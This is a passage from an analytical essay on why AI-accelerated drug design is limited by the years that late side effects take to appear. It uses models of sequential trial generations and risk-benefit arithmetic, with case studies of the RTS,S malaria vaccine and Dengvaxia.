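- If it keeps pace with the supply of AI researchers, the standard forecast of explosive progress is unchanged.
- If it improves more slowly than that supply but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

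Trammell does not know which case is realistic. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time.

Part of the limit comes from serial depth, the number of steps that must happen in order because each depends on the result of the one before. More computers can run more experiments at once, but each experiment contains calculations that must wait for earlier ones to finish. Only an advance such as a faster chip can reduce the time that sequence takes.

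Trammell's model concerns research in general, and AI research in particular, and does not cover how long a drug takes to cause harm. Either serial depth or latency can occur without the other. A mathematical proof may need a thousand sequential steps that each take a fraction of a second, while a trial of one drug may need only one wait, which could last ten years. Better tools can raise Trammell's ceiling, but they cannot make a given harm appear sooner in people who take the same drug in the same way.

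Both problems can occur at once in medicine. The total delay then depends on how many rounds of human testing must be done one after another and how long each takes.

### Many treatments at once and successive generations

If all the treatments are ready at the start, testing more of them barely lengthens the wait for safety results. Suppose AI systems design 1,000 treatments this year, and any late harms would appear within ten years. Testing them all at once would take ten years, rather than the 10,000 needed to test them one after another. If a tenth of them cause serious late harm, doctors would then have 900 treatments with good ten-year safety records. With 10,000 people on each treatment, the project would need ten million participants, a large but possible number.

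Testing 1,000 treatments makes the results harder to interpret. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, about 50 of them would appear to cause any given illness even if all were harmless. A stricter standard would reduce the false alarms but require more participants. Combinations are a bigger problem because 1,000 treatments make 499,500 possible pairs, and trials could test only a small share of them for harms that occur when someone takes both.

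The calculation changes if each new treatment has to build on what happened to patients who took the last one. Let d be the time needed to design a treatment. Suppose researchers then observe patients for L years, the minimum latency of the harm they are worried about, before starting on the next design. The time for g generations is:

total time = g × (d + L)

For five generations, the totals are:

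| Wait for late harms (L) | Total if design takes 8 years | Total if design takes 6 months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 45 years | 7.5 years | 6 times |
| 5 years | 65 years | 27.5 years | 2.4 times |
| 10 years | 90 years | 52.5 years | 1.7 times |

AI makes the design work 16 times faster in every row, but this helps less as the wait gets longer. Even if design took no time, the speed-up could not exceed (d + L)/L, where d is the original design time and L is the wait. With an original design time of eight years, a tenfold speed-up would require a wait of less than about 11 months. Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 is a tenfold speed-up, so for a chain of treatments like this one, it requires a wait close to his estimate of one year per drug.

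Researchers who stopped after exactly L years would see hardly any cases, so the real totals would be higher.

Testing more treatments at once can sometimes replace successive rounds of testing. Suppose each treatment for a disease has a 10% chance of being free of late harm, and researchers can't improve those odds by studying the failures. If they tested one treatment at a time and waited ten years for each result, they would need 100 years on average to find a safe one. Testing 50 together would give them a 99.5% chance of finding at least one within ten years.

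Testing treatments all at once instead of in sequence requires many more participants when the choices depend on one another. Suppose a safe treatment needs the right choice for each of five features, with ten options per feature, and researchers can identify the right choice for one feature only after settling the previous ones. Working through the features in order would take five generations of ten treatments, or 50 treatments. Testing every combination at once would take one generation of 100,000 treatments. With 10,000 people per treatment, that would require a billion participants instead of 500,000.

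Trammell describes an extreme version of this in AI research, using the hypothetical strategy of trying every possible model at once and choosing the best. A model with ten trillion parameters, each either 0 or 1, has 2 to the power of ten trillion possible versions. Just storing them all would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

Greater intelligence could help a lot by ruling out bad options before the trial. If an AI could narrow each of the five features to two plausible choices, researchers could test all 32 combinations in one trial of 320,000 people. They would still have to wait ten years to detect late harms, but they would need only one such wait instead of five.

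### Designing the next treatment without waiting

Researchers can usually start on the next generation of a drug long before they know the last one's late harms, but the formula assumes that they wait. To improve a drug, they may need to know only how well it works and what harm it does in the first year. Other harms may be found later, as with the diabetes risk of statins, which was found only after many trials.

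This is a serious reply to the argument from successive generations, and it rescues much of Amodei's forecast. Suppose design takes six months, a trial takes a year, and work on the next generation starts as soon as the trial ends. Five generations then take 7.5 years, even if some late harms take ten years to appear. Researchers keep following the earlier patients in the meantime:

| Generation | First patients treated | Longest follow-up after 7.5 years | Ten-year record complete |
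|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 0.5 | 7 years | Year 10.5 |
| 2 | Year 2 | 5.5 years | Year 12 |
| 3 | Year 3.5 | 4 years | Year 13.5 |
| 4 | Year 5 | 2.5 years | Year 15 |
| 5 | Year 6.5 | 1 year | Year 16.5 |

By year 16.5, researchers would have a ten-year record for all five generations. If they had waited ten years after each one, this would have taken 52.5 years. But when the fifth generation completes its trial in year 7.5, nobody has a ten-year record for any of them. Researchers have developed treatments faster than they could learn about late harm, and the newest treatment, presumably the best, has the shortest record.

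An undiscovered harm could also pass from one generation of treatments to the next. Suppose each generation introduces a new feature with a 10% chance of causing a serious late harm, and later generations keep that feature. The fifth generation has a 41% chance of carrying at least one such harm. Researchers who waited for safety follow-up each time could have removed any harmful feature before building on it.

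Older safety records are useful because later treatments inherit features from earlier ones. If the fifth treatment works much like the first, seven years of follow-up on the first are evidence about both. A harm that takes six years to appear would probably have shown up in people who took the first treatment, and researchers could look for its cause before many people had taken the fifth. The older records give little reassurance about features that only the newest treatment has.

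The older records will be useful only if somebody keeps collecting them. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that monitoring must continue after approval, but companies may have little interest in following patients on a drug they have already replaced. Patients may also switch whenever something better comes out. Someone who took all five treatments in turn and developed cancer in year 12 could not easily tell which one had caused it. And if everyone switched every 18 months, nobody would learn what happens to people who take one treatment for six years, and that information was essential for natalizumab.

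Starting early does not work when the benefit takes a long time to appear. A one-year trial cannot show whether a drug given to healthy 50-year-olds prevents Alzheimer's at 75, so researchers would not know what to improve in the next version. Amodei writes that drugs against ageing will need a faster way to learn from each attempt, and suggests that reliable biological measures of ageing may matter most. These measures would be surrogate endpoints, which need long-term data to validate them.

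Some evidence on ageing could still come quickly. Suppose a drug halves the death rate among 80-year-olds, of whom about 5% would otherwise die each year. In a one-year trial with 1,000 people per group, researchers would expect about 25 deaths on the drug and 50 on placebo. Chance typically changes that difference by about nine, so they would probably notice the benefit. But they could not confirm Amodei's forecast that people will live to 150 until someone reached that age, which would take a person who is 80 today another 70 years.

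### Where AI-designed treatments stand in late 2026

Transformer reported that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market by August 2026. One of the most advanced candidates is rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring from Insilico Medicine. In a Phase 2a trial (a small, early test of whether a drug works) published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients took rentosertib for 12 weeks, which is too short to reveal a harm that takes years to appear.

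Other companies are further behind. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google's AI research, raised $5 billion in November but has not begun human trials, according to Newsroom America. Pfizer hopes to double the number of promising drugs it can successfully test in late-stage trials. Its chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, said AI was already helping, but gradually.

The clearest gains so far are in design and paperwork. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations that develop medicines. Liu (2026) reports some of the results in *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？*. Divergence Labs used Claude, Anthropic's AI, to produce 35,000 antibody designs in about a month. BigHat Biosciences designed and tested 1,010 variants of its molecules in about ten weeks. Enveda cut staff review time for a 1,061-page set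 of manufacturing documents from more than 25 hours to less than three. As Liu points out, these results do not show that AI makes drugs more likely to succeed in patients.

Anthropic has also begun developing drugs itself, including treatments for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. One project came with its purchase of Mithril Medicine, a company with one full-time employee. Liu reports that Mithril's founder used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories and took a treatment from an idea to promising early results in mice in less than 18 months. Human trials could start in late 2028 at the earliest, and design and preparation will have taken up to about three and a half years by then. If the treatment causes a harm that takes at least ten years to develop, the first case could not appear before late 2038.

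## Whether to treat many people before late harms could have shown

Doctors and patients have to decide whether to use a new treatment long before anyone can be sure of its late effects. Knowing that harms may take years to appear is not enough to make that decision, because accepting an unknown risk can be sensible when the alternative is dying of the disease. They have to weigh the damage a late harm could do before anyone noticed it against the harm of going without the treatment.

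### The cost of wide early use

Suppose R people start a treatment each year, it will eventually harm a share p of them, and researchers recognise the harm T years after the first dose. The number of people harmed by treatment that began before anyone knew is about:

R × T × p

If R is 10 million, T is ten years and p is 1%, that comes to one million people. If latencies followed the pattern of Lorvane's cancer, about 25,000 of them would have developed the harm by year ten. The other 975,000 would develop it later, even if doctors stopped using the treatment at that point.

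Fewer people are harmed if trial participants started the treatment h years before it went on sale and researchers kept following them. The number harmed is then R × (T − h) × p. With seven years of human testing, h could be as high as seven, and 300,000 people would be harmed. If AI helped companies finish testing in one year, the same drug would harm 900,000. Patients would also get its benefits six years sooner, so the extra harm is not by itself a reason to test slowly.

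Everyone who takes the drug shares this risk. Suppose doctors think there is a 10% chance that a drug will harm 1% of its users. Each patient's risk is then 0.1%. If 100 million patients faced independent risks of 0.1%, about 100,000 would be harmed, give or take a few hundred. But these patients' risks all depend on whether the drug is harmful, so it will harm either nobody or about a million people.

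Using several drugs makes the worst outcome less likely. If ten unrelated drugs each went to 10 million of these patients, the average number harmed would still be 100,000, but a million would be harmed only if all ten drugs were harmful, which has a one in ten billion chance of happening. But the chance that at least one drug is harmful is 65%, compared with 10% for a single drug. Drugs that work in the same way might also share a flaw, which would remove much of the protection against the worst outcome.

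### The cost of waiting

Kelsey Piper's 2023 essay *The Costs of Caution* is about the pace of AI development, but much of it applies to holding back a treatment. She argued that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of the about 150,000 deaths that occur every day. AI might supply hundreds of millions of excellent biomedical researchers, where there are now tens of thousands. A cure for cancer once expected in 2200 might then arrive within years.

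Piper nevertheless wanted AI development to slow down, because an AI catastrophe could be impossible to recover from. That reason for caution is weaker for a single drug. Harm to a million people would be a disaster, but doctors could stop prescribing the drug and society would survive.

Some readers replied that medicine already accepts this kind of loss, since patients die while trials are under way. Others doubted that good treatments would reach the poor, many of whom still die of curable diseases. One reader thought that human trials and manufacturing would limit progress more than a shortage of researchers would. The reply was that a cure in 2040 instead of 2200 would be an enormous gain even if trials took years.

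By the same reasoning, ten extra years of safety follow-up would still leave the cure 150 years early, but it would come too late for people who died in the 2040s. At 150,000 deaths a day, nearly 550 million people die in ten years. If a treatment could have prevented 1% of those deaths, about 5.5 million people would die because of the wait.

Eichler, Baird and colleagues (2015), in *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways*, argue that patients with slow diseases, as a group, can't wait longer for a treatment than patients with fast ones. They define a "treatment window of opportunity", which opens at diagnosis and closes when treatment can no longer help. If the number of new patients is steady, the window closes for one year's worth of patients during each year of delay, whether the disease takes two years or thirty. But the length of the window matters a great deal for an individual,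 because someone with 25 years left can wait ten years and still benefit.

The first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, shows how a delay can lead to deaths without adding much evidence. The European Medicines Agency judged its safety acceptable in July 2015, but the main trial had found more meningitis and cerebral malaria (malaria that affects the brain) among vaccinated children, and more deaths among vaccinated girls, than in the comparison group. The World Health Organization (WHO) asked for large pilot programmes before wider use. According to Works in Progress' *Why we didn't get a malaria vaccine sooner*, the pilots took four years to set up because researchers had to raise money and hire staff. Vaccination began in 2019, and WHO recommended the vaccine in October 2021, after two years of results.

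Gavi's *It Took 35 years to Get a Malaria Vaccine. Why?* cites an estimate that the vaccine could save 14,000 to 51,000 young children a year. At that rate, vaccination during the four years of preparation would have saved 56,000 to 204,000 lives. The true figure is probably lower, because manufacturers and clinics would have needed time to reach full scale. According to the article, most researchers think the extra study was justified. But only the two years of observation produced evidence about safety, and faster funding could have shortened the four years of preparation.

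A waiting period can also be useless because no late harm could appear during it. If nobody is taking a drug, postponing its launch by ten years adds no follow-up. If a group has just started taking it and the harm cannot appear before year eight, a two-year pause is too short to detect that harm. The Petrie-Flom Center article on AI and drug approval recommends that regulators state which uncertainty each requirement is meant to resolve. Applying that recommendation to waiting periods would rule out both of these delays.

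### Comparing the two

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a treatment will eventually kill 1% of the people who take it. The expected loss is 10% × 1%, or 0.1% of those treated. If the treatment also saves the lives of 1% of those treated, the benefit is ten times the expected loss. Even if the harm is real, the treatment would save as many people as it killed, and those it killed would have lived for some years first.

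More generally, a treatment saves more lives than it is expected to cost if:

s > q × m

If a treatment saves 1% of patients but might have a late harm that would kill 20% of them, it is worthwhile only if the chance of that harm is below 5%, since 5% of 20% is 1%. Early results cannot show what share of patients a late harm would kill, so the decision depends on other evidence, such as the record of similar drugs.

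The answer is often different for healthy people. A drug that prevents a disease might save only 0.05% of those who take it, because most would never have got the disease. An expected loss of 0.1% is then twice the benefit. Healthy people can also usually wait for more evidence and still take the drug in time.

Short life expectancy favours early treatment. If a harm takes 15 years to appear and only one patient in ten will live that long, the expected loss falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reasons similarly about when to launch advanced AI, which he compares to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He concludes that old and sick people should prefer an earlier launch than young and healthy people should.

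Children have more time to develop a late harm and more life to lose. If a harm takes 15 years to appear, a child treated at ten could die of it at 25, about 55 years early, whereas someone treated at 70 who died of it at 85 might lose six years. But saving a child's life also saves more years, so a child's age is a much stronger reason for caution when the child is healthy than when the treatment might be lifesaving. Young children cannot consent to the risk, and their developing bodies may be vulnerable in ways that adults' bodies are not, as were those of girls whose mothers took DES while pregnant with them.

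The decision also depends on whether stopping the treatment prevents the harm. The figure of one million people harmed applies if a single dose is enough to cause it. If the harm occurred only in people who took a tablet for at least five years, everyone who had started less than five years ago could avoid it by stopping, and the number would fall to 500,000. People cannot undo a vaccination or a permanent change to their genes, so such treatments need stronger evidence or a larger benefit.

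### Dengvaxia

These comparisons add up lives without considering whose lives they are. Dengvaxia, the first licensed vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease dengue, shows why that can be a problem. After licensing it in early 2016, the Philippines began vaccinating schoolchildren aged nine and ten. By November 2017, more than 830,000 had received at least one dose. The manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, then announced that the vaccine increased the risk of severe dengue in people who had never had the disease. A second dengue infection is often worse than the first, and the vaccine seems to act like a first infection without symptoms.

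WHO's *Background Paper on Dengue Vaccines* (2018) gives the rates of severe dengue over five years in trial participants aged nine and over:

| Before vaccination | Severe cases per 1,000 vaccinated | Severe cases per 1,000 unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Had already had dengue | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Had never had dengue | 4.0 | 1.7 |

In *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues (2019) assumed that 15% of the vaccinated Filipino children had never had dengue, which put about 125,000 at increased risk. They still estimated that vaccination would reduce severe cases by about 70% over five years, preventing about ten for each one it caused. For these figures, they assumed that one or two doses have the same effects as three, although most of the children had not received all three.

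By the rates in the table, vaccinating all the children prevents more severe cases than it causes if at least 38% of them have already had dengue. WHO's advisers, however, preferred to test each child and vaccinate only those who had had the disease. They thought countries could consider vaccinating without a test only where at least 80% of nine-year-olds had already had dengue. One of their concerns was that mass vaccination would put children at risk whom a test could identify.

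The suspension also damaged public trust in other vaccines. Many people blamed the vaccine whenever a vaccinated child became seriously ill with dengue, and doctors could not tell which of these cases the vaccine had caused. A late harm can therefore do damage beyond the people it affects, even when the treatment helps far more people than it harms.

### Policies between treating everyone and waiting

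One option is to treat a small group years before everyone else. A group of 10,000 would eventually have about 100 cases of a harm that affects 1% of people, so it could reveal a common late harm soon after the minimum latency. It would probably miss a harm that affects one person in 100,000.

Researchers found the problem with Dengvaxia through an early group of recipients. The extra risk became apparent only about two years after the first dose, and no child in the Philippine programme had been vaccinated that long when it stopped. More than 30,000 children had joined the trials, many of them years earlier. In 2016, WHO's advisers had already noted that there was little evidence on older children who had never had dengue, because only 10% to 20% of participants had given blood before vaccination. Sanofi later used a new test on stored blood from all participants to infer who had previously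 had dengue. Keeping samples may let researchers answer questions that nobody could answer when the trial began.

People close to death have the most to gain from an untested treatment, but most will die before a ten-year harm could appear. The early group therefore also has to include people likely to live at least that long, who have less reason to take the risk.

A second option is to expand use gradually. As in the RotaTeq trial, this limits the damage from early harms, but it offers less protection against late ones. If the number of people starting a drug doubles every year, about half of everyone who has ever taken it started within the last year.

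The table compares three policies over ten years for a drug that 10 million new people could start each year. It assumes a 10% chance that the drug eventually kills 1% of users. It also assumes that anyone not treated in the year they could first start the drug loses the benefit.

| Policy | People treated | Deaths if the harm is real | Expected net lives saved if the drug saves 1% | Expected net lives saved if the drug saves 0.05% |
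|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 100 million | 1 million | 900,000 | −50,000 |
| Start with 10,000 and double each year | 10.2 million | 102,000 | 92,000 | −5,000 |
| Treat only an early group of 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 90 | −5 |

For the drug that saves 1%, both cautious policies lead to hundreds of thousands more deaths. For the drug that saves 0.05%, treating the early group is worthwhile. It leads to five more deaths on average, but if the drug proves safe in that group after ten years, treating everyone from then on would save about 5,000 people a year.

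Regulators can combine these approaches. Eichler and colleagues propose approving a drug first for a limited group, usually patients with few other options, and then widening or narrowing its use as evidence arrives. They consider this the only workable approach for drugs that prevent Alzheimer's disease, which people may have to start taking 15 to 20 years before symptoms appear. Companies would have to agree in advance on what evidence to collect, and regulators would need the power to withdraw the drug. *Enhancing translational research impact through collaborative process innovation* reports that the proposal led to a pilot by the European Medicines Agency, but that earlier access with less evidence exposed regulators and those who pay for drugs to more risk.

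A third measure is to make continued follow-up a condition of approval. Follow-up cannot reveal a harm before the minimum latency has passed, but it can stop the harm from going unnoticed for years afterwards. In the example with 10 million new users a year, a harm will affect 800,000 people if researchers recognise it in year eight, and two million if they don't recognise it until year 20.

CIOMS considers voluntary reports too unreliable for detecting late harms, partly because they don't show how many people took the drug. It recommends patient registers linked to medical records. European regulators can require companies to run safety studies after approval, but CIOMS found no clear criteria for when a treatment needs long-term study.

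Finally, some people can stay on a different treatment, or wait for the new one, so that researchers have a comparison group. The malaria vaccine pilots did this in 158 areas of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi. Half of the areas, chosen at random, introduced the vaccine in 2019. *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024) reports that 652,673 children had received a first dose by April 2021. Hospital admissions for meningitis were 0.63 times as common in the vaccinating areas as expected from the comparison areas, and admissions for cerebral malaria were 1.03 times as common. The vaccine's effect on deaths was similar in girls and boys. The confidence interval for meningitis ran from 0.22 to 1.79, so a moderate increase remained possible, but one as large as in the original trial was unlikely.

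Ordinary side-effect reports could not have settled the question, as Schellenberg, Hamel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing safety in the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine implementation programme*. They tend to miss late reactions, and coincidental illnesses soon after a dose could have made the vaccine look dangerous. Most doses were given at ages when children received no other vaccine, so doctors in the comparison areas would have had no reason to report the same illnesses as possible side effects.

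CIDRAP's *RTS,S malaria vaccine averted 1 in 8 deaths among eligible kids* reports that after 46 months, vaccination had reduced deaths among eligible children by 13.2%. In the comparison areas, 6,152 children of the same ages had died, and introducing the vaccine there too might have saved about 800 of them. But the comparison gave the clearest evidence yet that the vaccine saves lives, and according to LSHTM's *Expert comment*, 25 countries are now introducing malaria vaccines for more than 10 million children a year. When there are too few doses for everyone, choosing at random who goes first need not cause extra deaths.

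A delayed start normally provides a comparison only until the delay ends. In the malaria pilots the comparison may last longer, because children who were too old for the vaccine when it reached their area will presumably never receive it. Many years from now, researchers could still compare them with children who were vaccinated.

### Whether later AI could cure the harm

Someone who expects rapid medical progress might accept late harms, reasoning that doctors will be able to cure them by the time they appear. Bostrom expects superintelligence to devise cures for all diseases. If that happened within ten years, a cancer that a drug caused in year 12 might be easy to treat.

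The delay before the harm appears supports this argument. In the example of a million people harmed, 975,000 are still well when researchers recognise the problem, so there would be time to develop a cure or remove early tumours. Testing the cure need not take another ten years, because people who were already ill would have good reason to accept a treatment with a short safety record, and researchers could quickly learn from a trial whether it worked.

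The argument still depends on doctors recognising the harm, which requires someone to have kept following the patients. The harm must also be reversible, or appear slowly enough to treat. A cure for cancer would not help someone who died suddenly of a stroke, and a woman who lost her fertility at 20 might get it back too late to have the family she wanted. Finally, the cure must reach people wherever they took the original drug, which can be slow, as it was with the malaria vaccine.

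If a cure has a chance c of arriving in time, the expected loss in the earlier calculation becomes q × m × (1 − c). For the preventive drug that saves 0.05%, a 50% chance of a cure reduces the expected loss from 0.1% to 0.05%, which only equals the benefit. A 90% chance reduces it to 0.01%, and taking the drug early becomes worthwhile. But c may be lower for late harms than for other illnesses, because a harm that AI systems failed to predict probably involves biology that they did not understand.

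Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of human-level general intelligence would quickly reduce death rates, because many new treatments would have to pass long trials and then reach people around the world. His hope of universal cures depends on more capable systems, and nobody knows when those will arrive.

Rapid progress would also give healthy people a reason to wait. If medicine ten years from now could cure a cancer that a drug had unexpectedly caused, it could probably also offer a safer version of the drug. A healthy 40-year-old could wait for that version, but a patient with two years to live would die before it arrived.
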